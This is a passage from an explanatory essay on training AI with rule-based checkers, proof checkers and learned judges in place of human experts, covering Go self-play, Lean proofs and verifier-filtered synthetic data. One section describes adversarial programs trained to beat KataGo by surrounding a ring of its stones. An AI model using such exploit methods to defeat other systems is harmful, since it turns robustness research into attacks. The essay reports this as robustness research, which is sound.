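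They also used a new network to produce training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. An equally strong network would do that by luck only about 2% of the time. A hospital can't test a new reporting model this way, because it has no rule for deciding which of two reports is better.

### A weakness that self-play missed

A program trained with a perfect scoring rule can still have weaknesses. KataGo is a strong, freely available Go program that also learned through self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program just to beat it. In the most successful attack, the second program slowly surrounds a ring of KataGo's stones, and KataGo fails to defend the ring until it is too late. The attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million steps per move, thousands of times more than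 AlphaGo Zero. One of the researchers, an amateur player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat several programs that normally play far better than any person.

The rules would have scored these games correctly if KataGo had played them in training. It probably hadn't because two copies of the same program rarely get into such positions. Similarly, the model driving the kart in the racing game had no training examples from the edge of the track.

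KataGo's developers then added positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developers added positions from that attack, another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even with a long search. These win rates were lower than against the undefended program, and later versions may be better still, but a human player could easily have handled all these rings. The developers had seen no sign of the weakness in self-play, so somebody had to look for it.

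### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a *proof checker* can check a proof without an expert, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which people or models write a theorem and its proof in full detail. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

The most famous example so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether these equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved in September that they do, even when the outside force is smooth. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

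Lean was used at the end here. OpenAI doesn't explain what part proof checking played in training the model, so the result is better evidence that developers can confirm an answer without an expert than that they can train a model without one. DeepMind's AlphaProof comes closer to AlphaGo Zero. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay by the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton.

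AlphaProof needed those human proofs more than AlphaGo Zero needed human games. Two players who place stones at random still finish a game, and one of them wins, so AlphaGo Zero had wins and losses to learn from at the start. Random text almost never forms a valid proof of anything interesting, so a model that started from nothing would produce only failures, which would teach it little.

The Navier–Stokes agents also started from a great deal of human mathematics. They could read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on work by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their work was also central to a rival project by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had used AI to prove a related result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without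 friction.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa build a solution in infinitely many layers, each well behaved on its own. The mathematician Tao (2026) explains that the existing flow amplifies each small, rapidly varying correction until it dominates, and then the next correction is added in the same way. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already used this method to produce infinite speeds, but only with a rough outside force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Both AI projects appear to have produced infinite speeds with a smooth force.

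Martínez-Zoroa had developed these techniques in a 2021 dissertation, when most others in the field relied on computer simulations. Lean can confirm that such an approach works, but somebody has to think of trying it. AI systems may well be able to do that too. The agents at OpenAI had plenty of human ideas to build on, so their success doesn't show how far they would have got without those ideas.

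People also have to check that the statement in Lean means what they intended. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a problem, Lean may accept a correct proof of a different, much easier theorem. A correct proof can also be nearly impossible to follow. Quanta quotes Buckmaster calling the first AI-written proof in his project "the most horrendous I have ever read", although Lean had accepted the Euler result by 22 August. By November, again with heavy AI help, he, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu had a readable proof that infinite speeds can occur in the Euler equations without any outside force. It appears first in Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which lists new results by how well "digested" they are.

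De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. The comparison works well for checking answers but less well for choosing questions, because every game of Go has the same goal, while mathematicians have to decide what is worth proving.

For training data, though, proof checking removes most of the worry about model-influenced work, because a developer can use Lean to check any proof in an archive, whether a person or a model wrote it.

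### Filtering a model's answers

Most subjects have no checker as reliable as Lean, so researchers have also studied less reliable ones. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to compute eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe a matrix. When the model gave one answer per matrix, 20.2% were accurate to within 1%. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was accurate for 60.4% of the matrices. But the model's own probabilities did not reliably identify the accurate candidates, since the one it rated most probable was accurate only 19.2% of the time.

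The researchers then used the model's answers to train new models. A new model trained on ten million unfiltered answers, 50 times as many examples as the first model had, was worse than the first. When a perfect verifier removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

A verifier doesn't have to be perfect, and Feng and colleagues calculate how good it must be for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a share $p$ of the model's answers is wrong. The verifier accepts right answers with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. Right answers are the majority of the accepted data if

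$$(1-p)\,\phi > p\,\psi, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p < \frac{\phi}{\phi+\psi}$$

With unlimited data, a new model trained on the accepted answers becomes completely accurate below this threshold and completely wrong above it. Without a verifier, every answer is accepted, so $\phi$ and $\psi$ are both 1 and the threshold is 50%. A mediocre verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises the threshold to 75%, so a model that is wrong more than half the time could still train a better successor.

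This result is encouraging, but the simple formula treats all right answers alike, and a real verifier may be much worse at recognising some of them.

### A verifier that rejects rare cases

Suppose a hospital's model writes 1,000 synthetic case reports for training, 950 on common conditions and 50 on a rare disease. The model gets 80% of each group right. The verifier accepts 95% of the correct reports on common conditions but only 20% of the correct reports on the rare disease, because they look unusual. It also accepts 10% of the wrong reports.

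| | Written | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, common condition | 760 | 722 | 38 |
| Correct, rare disease | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Wrong | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 250 |

The filter raises accuracy, the usual measure of success, from 80% to 97%. The model's 20% error rate is also far below this verifier's threshold of about 90%. But the rare disease falls from 5% of the correct reports to 1.1%. If the next model writes reports in the proportions it learned, and the same verifier filters them, the share falls to 0.23% in the second round and 0.05% in the third. Training without a filter would at least not have pushed the share down.

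The hospital could discover the problem by having a specialist read 25 of the 250 rejected reports, chosen at random. Of the 250, 32 correctly describe the rare disease, so the sample would contain about three of these on average. Reading accepted reports would be much less useful, because nearly all of them are right. The check works only if the specialist can recognise the disease.

Stricter checking can help or hurt, depending on how the model is trained. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies linear regression with a verifier that measures every error exactly and accepts only answers within a set distance of the truth. When training updates only some of the model's coefficients, as developers often do to save computing power, tightening the limit first improves the model and then makes it worse. Fewer examples pass, and those can be the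 ones the model already handled well. A sufficiently strict limit can reduce the original error quickly over repeated rounds if training updates every coefficient.

### How a model comes to share its verifier's mistakes

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, ask where repeated filtering leads in the end. Their verifier has its own belief about the right coefficients, $\theta_c$, which may differ from the true ones. It accepts an answer if it is close enough to what this belief predicts. Yi and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions, with growing amounts of accepted data, the model's coefficients $\hat\theta$ converge to $\theta_c$. Apart from sampling error, the expected squared distance after $k$ rounds is at most

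$$\rho^{2k}\,\lVert\hat\theta_0-\theta_c\rVert^2$$

for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. A stricter verifier makes this happen faster but doesn't change the end point.

A model can therefore improve for a while and then get worse. Suppose the true value of a single coefficient is 6, the verifier believes it is 5, the model starts at 10, and each round halves the model's distance from the verifier's belief:

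| Round | Model's value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 5.63 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 5.31 | 0.69 |
| In the long run | 5 | 1 |

The developer should stop after the second round, but can only tell this by measuring the error against something other than the verifier. This problem doesn't arise in Go and Lean, because the developer's goal is itself a win under the rules or a valid proof.

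Some researchers think a model can be its own verifier. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, prove that under certain conditions, a model that keeps only the outputs it is confident about can avoid collapse even when all its training data are synthetic. This result is useful for keeping a model stable but less helpful for correcting it, since confidence comes from what the model has already learned. Keisha and colleagues' deteriorating model was sometimes confident when it was wrong, and a confidence filter would have kept those answers. The eigenvalue model couldn't pick out its best answers either.

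### Judges that learned from experts

Where there are no rules or proof checkers, developers often use a *learned judge*, a model trained to tell good answers from bad ones. One example is a reward model trained on hired experts' choices. A learned judge can mark millions of answers, but its standard comes from the people whose work or opinions it was trained on.

Yi and colleagues showed this with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real pictures, then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. With no filter, the pictures got much worse. When a judge kept only the most realistic 10%, they improved greatly. Their score for distance from real pictures (lower is better) reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real pictures.

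The judge had been trained on the same 60,000 real pictures, so most of the human data reached the generator indirectly, through the judge, even though the model appeared to be teaching itself. Judges trained on fewer real pictures helped less, and with the weakest ones the generator stopped improving early or got worse. Even the best judge rejected too many of the digits that were hard to generate, much as the hospital's verifier did with the rare disease.

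A model that is good at a task isn't always a good judge of it. Feng and colleagues used Llama-3 to select news summaries written by an older model, Llama-2. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on its selections worked about as well as training on a random selection. Llama-2's own selections worked better. The researchers think this was because its selections were easy to learn from, so this result isn't evidence that models can generally judge their own work. They recommend estimating how often a judge accepts good and bad answers before training on its selections, which requires some answers whose quality is already known.

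Feng and colleagues argue that ranking answers is much easier than writing them, which suggests that a developer needs less expert time to train a judge than to collect demonstrations. That is probably true for a news summary but less clear for a legal document that takes an hour to assess. A judge also goes out of date, as a rubric does, and models trained on the answers it selects will go out of date with it until someone trains it on new opinions.

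### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton think AI can escape this dependence. They argue in their essay that the best models will soon have little left to learn from human data in fields such as mathematics and programming. They say future systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, using measurements such as a patient's heart rate, a student's exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. They point out that if a person judges an action before anyone has seen its results, the system can't discover methods that the person underrates. AlphaGo Zero found corner sequences that professionals hadn't known, and a judge trained on professional opinion might have marked them down.

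In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The achievements in Go and mathematics fit both positions. Silver and Sutton can treat them as early examples of what will happen in other fields, while Kapoor and his colleagues can attribute them to unusually favourable subjects.

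The disagreement is about how many other subjects can supply results in the same way. Programming largely can, because tests run in seconds. Medicine is much slower. The Swedish breast-screening trial took about two years to find roughly 170 interval cancers. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second during its first three days, so it produced that many results in nine seconds. A Go program can also lose a million games without hurting anyone, but doctors can't let a model try out treatments at random. And when doctors act on a model's warnings, they change the outcomes it would learn from.

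More data and better simulations could shorten some of these delays, but they would help less with work whose quality can't be measured by its results. A translated novel may sell well because of its cover, and a reader who knows only one of the two languages can't tell whether the translator caught the author's tone. A developer could train a model to increase sales, but would still need a good translator to judge the translation.
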